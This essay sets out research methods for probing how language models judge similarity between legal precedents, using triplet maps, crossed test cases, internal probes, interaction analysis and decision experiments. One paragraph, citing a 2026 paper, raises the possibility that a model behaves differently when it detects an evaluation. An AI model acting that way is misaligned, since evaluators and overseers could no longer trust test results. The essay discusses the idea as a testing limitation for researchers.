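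A few dozen items can be enough to fix their positions approximately under good conditions. Ellenberg and Jain scattered 10 to 45 points at random in one to five dimensions, recorded every triplet answer without error, and had a program build new maps from the answers alone. The largest displacement of any point fell roughly as the inverse square of the number of points, so tripling the points cut it about ninefold. They call this very modest evidence, because the program may have missed the rival maps that differ most. The bound they proved is weaker. For thirty cases spread almost evenly along a line, it guarantees only that no case is out of place by more than about a quarter of the line's length.

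Precedents are a harder case than random points, because many legal facts are simply present or absent. Five such facts can combine in 32 ways. In two hypothetical models, the distance between two cases is the total weight of the facts on which they differ. One model gives the facts weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the other gives them 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The models agree on all 14,880 triplets, because in both, each fact outweighs all the lesser facts combined. But the most important fact counts twice as much as the next in the first model and ten times as much in the second. More precedents with the same five facts can't distinguish the models, since the set already contains every combination.

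The ordering does exclude some other weights. If the weights were 10, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the second and third facts together would outweigh the first, and some answers would change. So the researcher can claim that the first fact outweighs the other four combined, but can't say by how much. Facts that come in degrees would help to estimate the weights more closely. For example, if the owner told two outsiders in one precedent, ten in another and fifty in a third, the researcher can look for the number at which the model's answer changes.

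Thirty varied precedents should therefore show roughly which cases a model groups together, but ratios of distances remain doubtful. Refitting the map many times shows which positions are stable, though a few refits may not be enough. When Ellenberg and Jain built 50 maps from the same answers about 25 points, one point usually moved the most, but the largest single move was by a different point.

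### Facts that always occur together

Suppose a collection contains fifteen disputes between biotech companies that took no security measures and fifteen between software companies that all did. One model matches cases by industry and another by whether the companies took security measures. The two models give identical answers to every triplet, because two cases match on industry exactly when they match on security measures.

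Asking more triplets about these thirty cases, or repeating the same ones, can't distinguish the models. Any two cases differ in both facts or in neither, so only the sum of the two facts' weights affects the answers. A sum of 4 could be all security, all industry or any split between them. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about video, gives the general result that a set of changes reveals which inputs a system uses only if the changes vary enough to cover each input independently, so sharpening one change can't replace adding a different one.

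A crossed pair of precedents breaks the link:

| Case | Industry | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| New dispute | Biotech | None |
| Precedent 1 | Biotech | Strong |
| Precedent 2 | Software | None |

A model that judges similarity by industry will pick precedent 1, and one that judges it by security will pick precedent 2. The researcher can then offer the same two precedents for a second dispute, about a software company with strong security. Both models should now switch precedents. A model that picks precedent 1 both times may just be biased toward that text, perhaps because it is longer or more vivid.

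A few accidental exceptions in a collection are a poor substitute for deliberately varying industry and security independently. Suppose the thirty cases include 14 software companies with security, 14 biotech companies without it, and one exception in each industry. Only 420 of the 12,180 triplets then set industry against security, so a random sample of 440 would contain about 15 of them. All 420 include at least one of the two exceptional cases, so an oddity in either could distort the result. If the four combinations of industry and security were about equally common, a sample of the same size would contain about 60 such triplets, drawn from the whole collection.

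Confounded facts can also make a model look more like a lawyer than it is. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that researchers who use only natural examples may overestimate the agreement between systems that rely on different features. In the biotech collection, a lawyer who judges similarity by security and a model that judges it by industry would agree on every triplet, so their kappa would be perfect. The paper recommends combining natural examples with controlled ones, which for precedents means adding invented or edited cases to the real ones.

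In earlier experiments, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) deliberately used the same kind of ambiguity. For *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, they gave GPT-3 models labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models relied much more on some features, such as whether a text was positive or negative, than on others, such as its punctuation. Such a bias can affect answers only when the two features point to different labels. Linhardt and colleagues used a conflict of this kind in the choice of "rat" or "meow" as the word closer to "cat", where "rat" matches by type and "meow" by association.

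Crossing separates only the facts that the researcher thought to cross. Precedent 2 also differs from the dispute in vocabulary, and perhaps in the size of the company or the kind of information. Using several crossed pairs from different industries makes it less likely that one of these other differences explains the result.

### Concepts that give the same answers

Even if the crossed pairs show that the model compares cases by security, it might be using security to assess either how careless the owner was or whether the information was still secret, much like the two systems that grouped the toy maker's case differently. These two concepts will often produce the same choice.

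A model's answers may also fail to show how many concepts it has. One model might have a single concept of reasonable precautions, to which locks contribute 3 and confidentiality agreements 1. Another might treat locks and agreements as separate concepts with weights of 3 and 1. Both models would assign the same distances between cases. A third might have no lasting standard and compare each pair of candidates on whichever fact most clearly separates them.

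A researcher can write a case that separates carelessness from loss of secrecy, because an owner can be careful and still lose the secret. But in the example of locks and agreements, no case can distinguish one concept with two parts from two concepts with the same weights. As far as similarity judgments go, these differ only in description.

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a finite record of someone's answers never settles which rule they are following. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic replies that the person's past answers fit another operation, "quus", just as well. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Under quus, the answer should have been 5, and nothing in the person's earlier sums shows that they meant plus. Barman, Naim and Asher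 (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*.

Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about prediction in the 1950s. Every emerald anyone has examined is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green if someone examines it before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence so far fits both descriptions, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

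The same problem arises with legal rules. Suppose no company in the collection has more than 500 employees. The model's answers fit the rule "match on security", but they also fit "match on security in companies with up to 500 employees, and on industry in larger ones". A crossed pair involving companies of 5,000 employees would separate these two rules, but it would not rule out a third that switches to industry above 10,000 employees. A few good tests can remove the biotech confound, but some rival rules of this kind will remain however many tests are run.

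Researchers can't solve the problem by appealing to how the model would answer in untested cases, because they have to infer those answers from the same finite record. Barman and colleagues give this reply to the suggestion that a speaker has a disposition to add, since one can equally ask whether it is a disposition to use plus or quus. They also report that models trained on sums up to a certain length were nearly perfect within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. This is weak evidence of a different rule, because long sums leave more room for ordinary mistakes, but it shows that success can end abruptly outside the tested range. They recommend extending the range systematically, which for precedents could mean repeating a crossed pair with companies of 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 employees.

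We also judge lawyers' grasp of legal concepts from finite evidence. An examiner passes a student after reading a handful of answers, and a client trusts a lawyer who has never handled quite the same dispute. If Kripke's argument made similarity tests worthless, it would make bar exams worthless too. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) treats rules as models of the regularities in people's behaviour, not as the source of that behaviour. On this view, a researcher who says a model "goes by security" is summarising its choices, as people do when they describe a colleague's understanding of the law.

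That is a good answer to the claim that orderings reveal nothing, but it doesn't justify the same confidence in a model as in a lawyer. According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), Kripke's Wittgenstein locates rules in public practice and shared standards of correction. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can produce the right sequence of numbers without following the rule of addition, because nobody holds it to the rule. Barman and colleagues make the narrower point that a speaker faces continuing correction, while a model under test faces a fixed list of questions. If a lawyer changed standard at 500 employees, an opponent would soon object, and the lawyer would have to defend the change or drop it.

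Developers and users also correct models, which weakens the contrast, though probably little of that correction concerns trade-secret precedents. A stronger reason for caution is that lawyers share a legal education and a lot of ordinary experience, so it is reasonable to expect one lawyer to extend a rule much as another would. A language model learned in a very different way, so a researcher has less reason to dismiss an odd rule without testing it.

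### Standards that the question creates

An ordering might also reflect a standard the model adopted because of how the researcher asked. Suresh and colleagues suggest something like this to explain why GPT-3's map changed with the task. A model of this type computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text, so the word may have no fixed meaning in the model.

Context changes people's judgments too, often for good reasons. In an example from Hahn and Chater, a cheque is some evidence that a buyer intends to pay, but much weaker evidence once we learn that the chequebook was stolen. They also describe experiments in which changing one attribute of a geometric figure affected its similarity to another figure more when the two already shared many attributes. A model that weights features differently in different contexts may therefore still have stable concepts, provided the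 differences follow a pattern that predicts its answers in new contexts.

Lawyers and models may judge the same triplets in different contexts. A model that gets each triplet in a new conversation sees only three cases at a time, so the rest of the collection can't influence its choice. A lawyer who answers 200 triplets in a row gets to know the whole collection and may start to look for the facts that vary most. This could explain some of the difference between their orderings, and giving a second group of lawyers only a few triplets each would show how much.

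A test can also look for standards that the model makes up on the spot. Suppose a model follows security over industry in 70% of crossed triplets. It might weigh the two facts in each triplet, or it might settle on one of them at the start of each conversation. The researcher can put ten crossed triplets into a single message and send it in many separate conversations. If the model weighs the facts separately for each triplet, all ten answers should follow the same fact in only about 3% of conversations. If it settles on one standard per conversation, they should do so every time. Uniform answers would be ambiguous, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next and could make later answers match, but mixed answers would be good evidence against a standard chosen once per conversation.

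A model might use one standard in tests and another in legal work. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated, a finite set of test results may fit more than one account of its aims. The argument assumes that some accounts predict the same behaviour on every test but different behaviour elsewhere, which is plausible for a system as complex as a language model. Similarity questions are easy to recognise as a test because practising lawyers seldom ask for a choice between two short summaries.

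The reverse inference is also risky, because two systems with different similarity patterns may do the same job equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) proves that this can happen with the internal codes of neural networks, and that the choice of test items can hide or exaggerate the difference.

### Narrowing down the accounts that remain

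Some accounts will always fit the results, so a test is useful for the accounts it rules out. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) recommends that an experiment meant to separate rival explanations use matched controls and specify in advance which result would count against which explanation.

For the biotech collection, the researcher might write down four accounts and what each predicts. In the table, "1" is the precedent that shares the dispute's industry, and "2" is the one that shares its lack of security. In the ordinary crossed pair, precedent 1 also reads more like the dispute.

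| What the model goes by | Ordinary crossed pair | Precedent 2 reworded to read more like the dispute | Companies of 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wording | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Security up to 500 employees, then industry | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The ordinary crossed pair is the best first test because it eliminates two accounts whatever the model answers. Each of the other tests eliminates either one account or three, for an average of 1.5 if all four accounts are equally likely. If the model picks precedent 1, the best second test is the reworded pair, which separates industry from wording. If it picks precedent 2, the best second test is the one with larger companies, which separates the two accounts based on security. Real answers are noisy, so each test needs several pairs of precedents, each presented in both orders.

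Vision researchers use the same strategy. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) points out that when two models give different answers about an item, any human answer is evidence against at least one of them. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six models of how people judge differences between faces, using a random set of faces, a systematic set and a set chosen to make the models disagree. On the last set, one model matched people's judgments significantly better than the other five. The researchers use the scores on that set to compare models, not as a general grade.

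The published result should describe the accounts that still fit the answers, including the range of possible weights and the kinds of case nobody tested. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* does part of this by attaching margins of error to the points on a map. Those margins depend on a map being the right kind of description, so the researcher still has to report other explanations in words. For the model in the example, a careful report might read: "In companies of up to 5,000 employees, the choices followed security, not industry or wording. Security outweighed industry by an unknown amount. The answers do not show whether the model was judging carelessness or loss of secrecy."

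The next test could ask a model which of two precedents is more similar to a new dispute. In the new dispute, a burglar broke into a well-guarded laboratory and posted its formula online. In the first precedent, an equally careful owner lost a recipe to a single rival who had bribed an employee. In the second, an owner left a design on a park bench and a newspaper printed it. A model that compares cases by how careful the owner was should pick the bribery precedent, while a model that compares them by whether the information is still secret should pick the newspaper one.

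## Checking the orderings against a model's internals and decisions

If a model picks the bribery precedent over the newspaper precedent, it is probably comparing cases by how careful the owner was. A researcher can look for the same standard in the numbers the model computes while reading, in its answers when asked directly which differences matter, and in its decisions. Agreement among these sources is stronger evidence than another batch of triplets because they have different weaknesses.

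### Reading legal facts from internal states

As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Zhang and Ashley looked for the 26 CATO factors in these lists. They used three open models that are small by current standards (1.7 to 8 billion parameters): Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B.

Their first tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high, the probe predicts that the factor is present. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the model's. Zhang and Ashley scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a passage with the factor a higher total than a passage without it. Guessing would score 0.5. At the best layer for each factor, the probes scored 0.998 to 1.000 on passages they had not been trained on.

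Their second tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's list of numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a stock of, in this case, 16,384 to 65,536. A number in the original list often mixes several kinds of information, but a feature is more likely to respond to one recognisable thing. At the best layer, a single feature could predict each factor with an AUC of 0.86 to 1.00. At the models' middle layers, five well-chosen features averaged about 0.99, while five random ones averaged 0.53 to 0.58.

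The main limit, which Zhang and Ashley point out, is that a classifier using only words and word pairs did almost as well, so the probes may be picking up wording. A language model wrote the passages, and three of the four published examples of missing security contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls". Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages in which somebody other than the plaintiff took the security measures, since these would keep the familiar words but lack the factor. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another check, training the probe on random labels for words. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels, it may be memorising words.

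A high score can also hide confusion between neighbouring factors. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best predictor of both F16 (someone could learn the secret by taking the product apart) and F25 (the defendant actually did). Only about 3.5% of the passages without F25 are F16 passages, so a feature that responded identically to both factors could still score about 0.98 on F25. The full list of numbers separates them, because it could not otherwise score at least 0.998. Scoring the two kinds of passage against each other would test the distinction directly.

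### Readable information may go unused

A model can carry information about a fact without using it to choose a precedent. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked the model's features twice, by how much the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

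They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that were on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The selection method explains part of this difference, since the shared features were on the second list because the answer was sensitive to them. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12% against 8.5%). Even so, most of what the probe relied on had little influence on the answer.

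In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small models trained on nested brackets carried readable information about nesting depth, but removing it had almost no effect on their behaviour. Conversely, in the vision models studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), replacing some internal states changed the model's count of objects, although probes could recover little about the count from those states. A probe's failure to find a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

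For precedents, the researcher could suppress the feature for the nondisclosure agreement while the model answers the valve triplet. If the choice moved from the glaze precedent to the hinge precedent, and suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength didn't move it, that would be good evidence that the choice depends on the feature. Zhang and Ashley propose such interventions as future work. Their results so far show that these models register the facts a trade-secret lawyer looks for, but not that the facts influence any choice.

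### Comparing choices with internal distances

A more direct check is whether the cases a model rates as similar also produce similar internal states in it. No published study appears to have done this for court cases, but *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did it for 5,000 common nouns and eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each trial, a model was given one noun and 16 candidates and picked the two most related to it. The researchers estimated how similar two nouns were from the pattern of these choices, then compared this with the distance between the nouns' internal states.

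The correlation between a model's forced choices and its internal states averaged 0.43, so the two shared about 18% of their variation. Free association, in which the model wrote five words of its own, did much worse at 0.18, which supports using forced choices such as triplets. But the internal states of other models predicted a model's own states far better than its choices did, with a correlation of 0.74. Adding the forced choices to the other models' states and two older measures of word meaning explained only about two more percentage points of the variation, so most of what the choices revealed was structure that all the models share.

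A correlation of 0.43 may understate the match, because each candidate appeared with a given noun only once and a single choice is noisy. The correlation was 0.35 when the researchers averaged each noun's internal state over ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when they recorded it as the noun appeared in the instructions for the choice task. A researcher comparing precedents should therefore record the model's state while it is answering the similarity question, with the legal issue named, rather than while it reads each case alone.

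A model's choices could be right even if they agree poorly with its internal distances. Its internal state reflects everything it has registered about a case, including the industry and the style of the summary, while a legal choice should depend on a few facts. A model that ignores the industry when it chooses a precedent, as a lawyer would, should make choices that differ from its overall internal distances. A better comparison would use only the internal features that represent particular legal facts.

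### Breaking an answer into interactions

Chen, Huang and colleagues hid the phrases of a criminal case in every combination and recorded how a model's score for its verdict changed. An earlier version of their paper, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), describes how they divided the score into interactions. An AND interaction adds a fixed amount, which can be negative, to the score when every phrase in a group is visible, and an OR interaction does so when at least one phrase in the group is visible.

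The valve dispute with two interchangeable precautions shows why they used both kinds. The log-odds of picking the glaze precedent were −1.5 with neither precaution, 1.8 with only the agreement, 1.7 with only the locked room, and 2.0 with both. Two descriptions fit these numbers exactly:

| | Agreement | Locked room | The pair | Total size of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | +3.3 | +3.2 | −3.0 if both are present | 9.5 |
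| With OR | +0.3 | +0.2 | +3.0 if either is present | 3.5 |

The researchers' program searches for the description with the smallest total, which here is the second. It is also easier to understand, since it means that any precaution will do.

This method has as many adjustable amounts as there are versions of the case, so it can fit any set of scores exactly, even random ones. A few large interactions usually accounted for nearly all of the scores, which is better evidence than the exact fit, since that proves nothing by itself.

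The share of effects that count as legitimate also depends on the description. If the law forbade any reliance on the locked room, 35% of the effects in the first row and 51% of those in the second would be legitimate under the researchers' rules, although the model's behaviour is identical. Their finding that more than half of the effects were unreasonable or wrong is therefore less precise than it appears.

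They also report that more than 60% of the effects cancelled each other out and that most of the strong interactions involved only a few phrases. They conclude that the models were guessing verdicts from isolated words. Some cancellation is normal, though, because real cases contain evidence for both sides. The score also covers only the words of the verdict, with no written reasoning before them, so it is weak evidence of what a model could work out at length.

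The method is still useful for finding particular faults, such as SaulLM's reliance on Bob's shovel when it judged Andy. BAI-Law, a Chinese legal model, did only slightly better on the same case: 44.5% of its effects were legitimate, compared with 41.5% for SaulLM. A triplet contains three disputes with three sets of parties, so a model could easily attribute one owner's locked room to another. If it still picked the right precedent, only a test that hides or edits the phrase about the room would reveal the mistake.

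### Asking for the important differences outright

A model can also compare two cases explicitly. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang and colleagues set three tasks, each with 253 pairs of trade-secret cases. Every case was a list of four factors. In the first task, the model listed all the distinctions between a new case and a precedent. In the second, it used CATO's hierarchy to judge whether one side could emphasise a given distinction and whether the other could downplay it. In the third, it had to find all the significant distinctions.

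All six models scored 100% on the first task. The last column below shows what each model would have scored on the third task if every pair had four distinctions, as in the published example, and the model judged each distinction independently with its accuracy from the second task.

| Model | One distinction judged correctly | Complete set correct | Complete set expected from four independent judgments |
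|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% | 54% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 78.7% | 34.0% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 22.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% | 18% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 30.0% | 0.0% | 1% |

Accumulated errors can explain the result for the reasoning version of Qwen3 but not for GPT-5. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and even with eight distinctions, GPT-5 should have been right about half the time. It may have lost track when it had to apply the rules repeatedly. The third task's cases may also have been harder, because the researchers generated cases separately for each task.

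The paper's title refers to the finding that models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens when wrong and 3,081 when right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, writing slightly more before its correct answers on both of the harder tasks. The pattern doesn't show that long deliberation causes mistakes, since hard questions take longer and produce more errors.

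No published study appears to have repeated these tasks on newer models, though the models of late 2026 may well do much better.

A researcher could compare explicit judgments with similarity choices by asking the same model for both. Suppose the model identifies the nondisclosure agreement as the significant difference between the valve dispute and the hinge precedent. If it also switches from the glaze precedent to the hinge precedent when the researcher deletes the agreement, its choices match its explicit judgment. If it doesn't switch, it may have learned the rule but not apply it when comparing cases. A model could also choose the precedents a lawyer would but fail to list the significant distinctions, as can happen with lawyers who rely on trained perception. The two tests should use the same materials, because a model that handles factor lists well may miss the same factors in a narrative.

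### Whether the most similar case governs the decision

The customer-service experiments that separated the outcomes of past cases from their facts suggest that a model may not follow the outcome of the case it calls most similar, even though in law a close precedent should normally count for more than a distant one. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, such as Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty. All the requests were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

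In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game because an update had removed its advertised co-op mode. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play and left other requests to discretion. The researchers showed DeepSeek the request alongside three near-copies that deserved denial. It denied the refund in all six tries when the near-copies were labeled "deny", and approved it in all six when the labels were changed to "approve".

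For every request, they wrote three near-copies whose facts favoured approval and three whose facts favoured denial, and showed each set with either decision recorded or with none. DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Their facts favour approval | Their facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

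Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by an average of 41.7 percentage points. Facts that favoured approval lowered it compared with facts that favoured denial, by 26.2 points when no decisions were recorded. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rise was 32.7 points and the drop was 21.0. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 only on recorded decisions, under invented policies, and found a rise of 30.9 points.

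The top left cell is the most relevant to the idea that similar cases govern decisions. There the past cases deserved approval, had received it, and were nearly identical to the request. Yet DeepSeek approved only 44.1% of the requests, compared with 55.1% when it saw no past cases.

One explanation is that the model responds to what the new request lacks compared with the past cases. A customer who played for three hours may look worse next to three who played for less than two. Courts distinguish precedents in a similar way, sometimes correctly. But the effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have denied (23.3 points). This comparison covered only 39 requests, so the true figures could differ by as much as 25 points. Even so, the model's decisions moved away from the human answer on many requests, which correct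 distinctions should not cause. Another explanation is that strong past cases raise the model's standard for approval, whatever the new request lacks. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

Past cases' outcomes had more effect when the cases were similar to the request. Changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts fell much less, from 29 points to 22. So a similarity ordering might predict how strongly a precedent's outcome pulls a decision toward it, but it would poorly predict the effect of the precedent's facts. The two sets of past cases also relied on partly different rules, so similarity may not explain the whole difference.

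Yao and colleagues did not ask the models which past case was most similar, and in the experiments described here, all three past cases had the same decision whenever the model was shown their decisions. A direct test would use two invented precedents that could each have gone either way. The researcher first asks the model which is more similar to the new dispute, without giving the outcomes. Then, in separate conversations, the model decides the dispute twice, once with the first precedent marked as a win for the owner and the second as a loss, and once with the outcomes swapped. If the more similar precedent governs, the decision should match its outcome both times. If the decision stays the same, the facts of the dispute or the rule probably outweigh both precedents. The disputes need to be close calls, since a precedent can hardly change a decision that the rules already settle.

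Models may also decide court cases differently from refunds. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on whether the lower court had followed precedent, but not on whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically. Law students had behaved similarly in the same experiment, while professional judges had responded to the sympathetic portrayal. GPT-4o is an old model, and the experiment covered only one appeal. The result suggests that a model can give precedent a lot of weight in a legal setting, but not that it follows whichever precedent it would call most similar.

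The most similar precedent is not always the right one to follow. For example, the clock precedent controls the valve dispute even though the glaze precedent is more similar to it.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

The three kinds of evidence are easiest to compare one fact at a time. A researcher can test whether deleting the nondisclosure agreement changes the similarity choice, whether a probe can detect the agreement when the wording varies, and whether deleting it changes the decision. The edits need controls, and the decisions should be close calls.

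| Changes the similarity choice | Readable in the internals | Changes the decision | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The fact is probably part of how the model understands these disputes. Suppressing the internal signal would test whether the model uses it for both tasks. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model counts the fact when it compares cases, but something else settles the decision, such as a rule or a precedent's outcome. This may be legally correct. |
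| Yes | No | Yes | The model uses the fact and the probe missed it, perhaps because it examined the wrong layer. |
| Yes | No | No | The choice may depend on wording that changed along with the fact. Repeat the edit in different words. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model uses the fact to decide, but the similarity question brought out a different standard. Name the legal issue and ask again. |
| No | Yes | No | The model registers the fact but shows no sign of using it, or another fact is acting as a substitute. |
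| No | No | Yes | The probe probably missed the fact, and the similarity question did not bring it out. Check first that the edit changed nothing else. |
| No | No | No | There is no evidence that the model uses the fact. Check that the summary states it clearly and that lawyers respond to it. |
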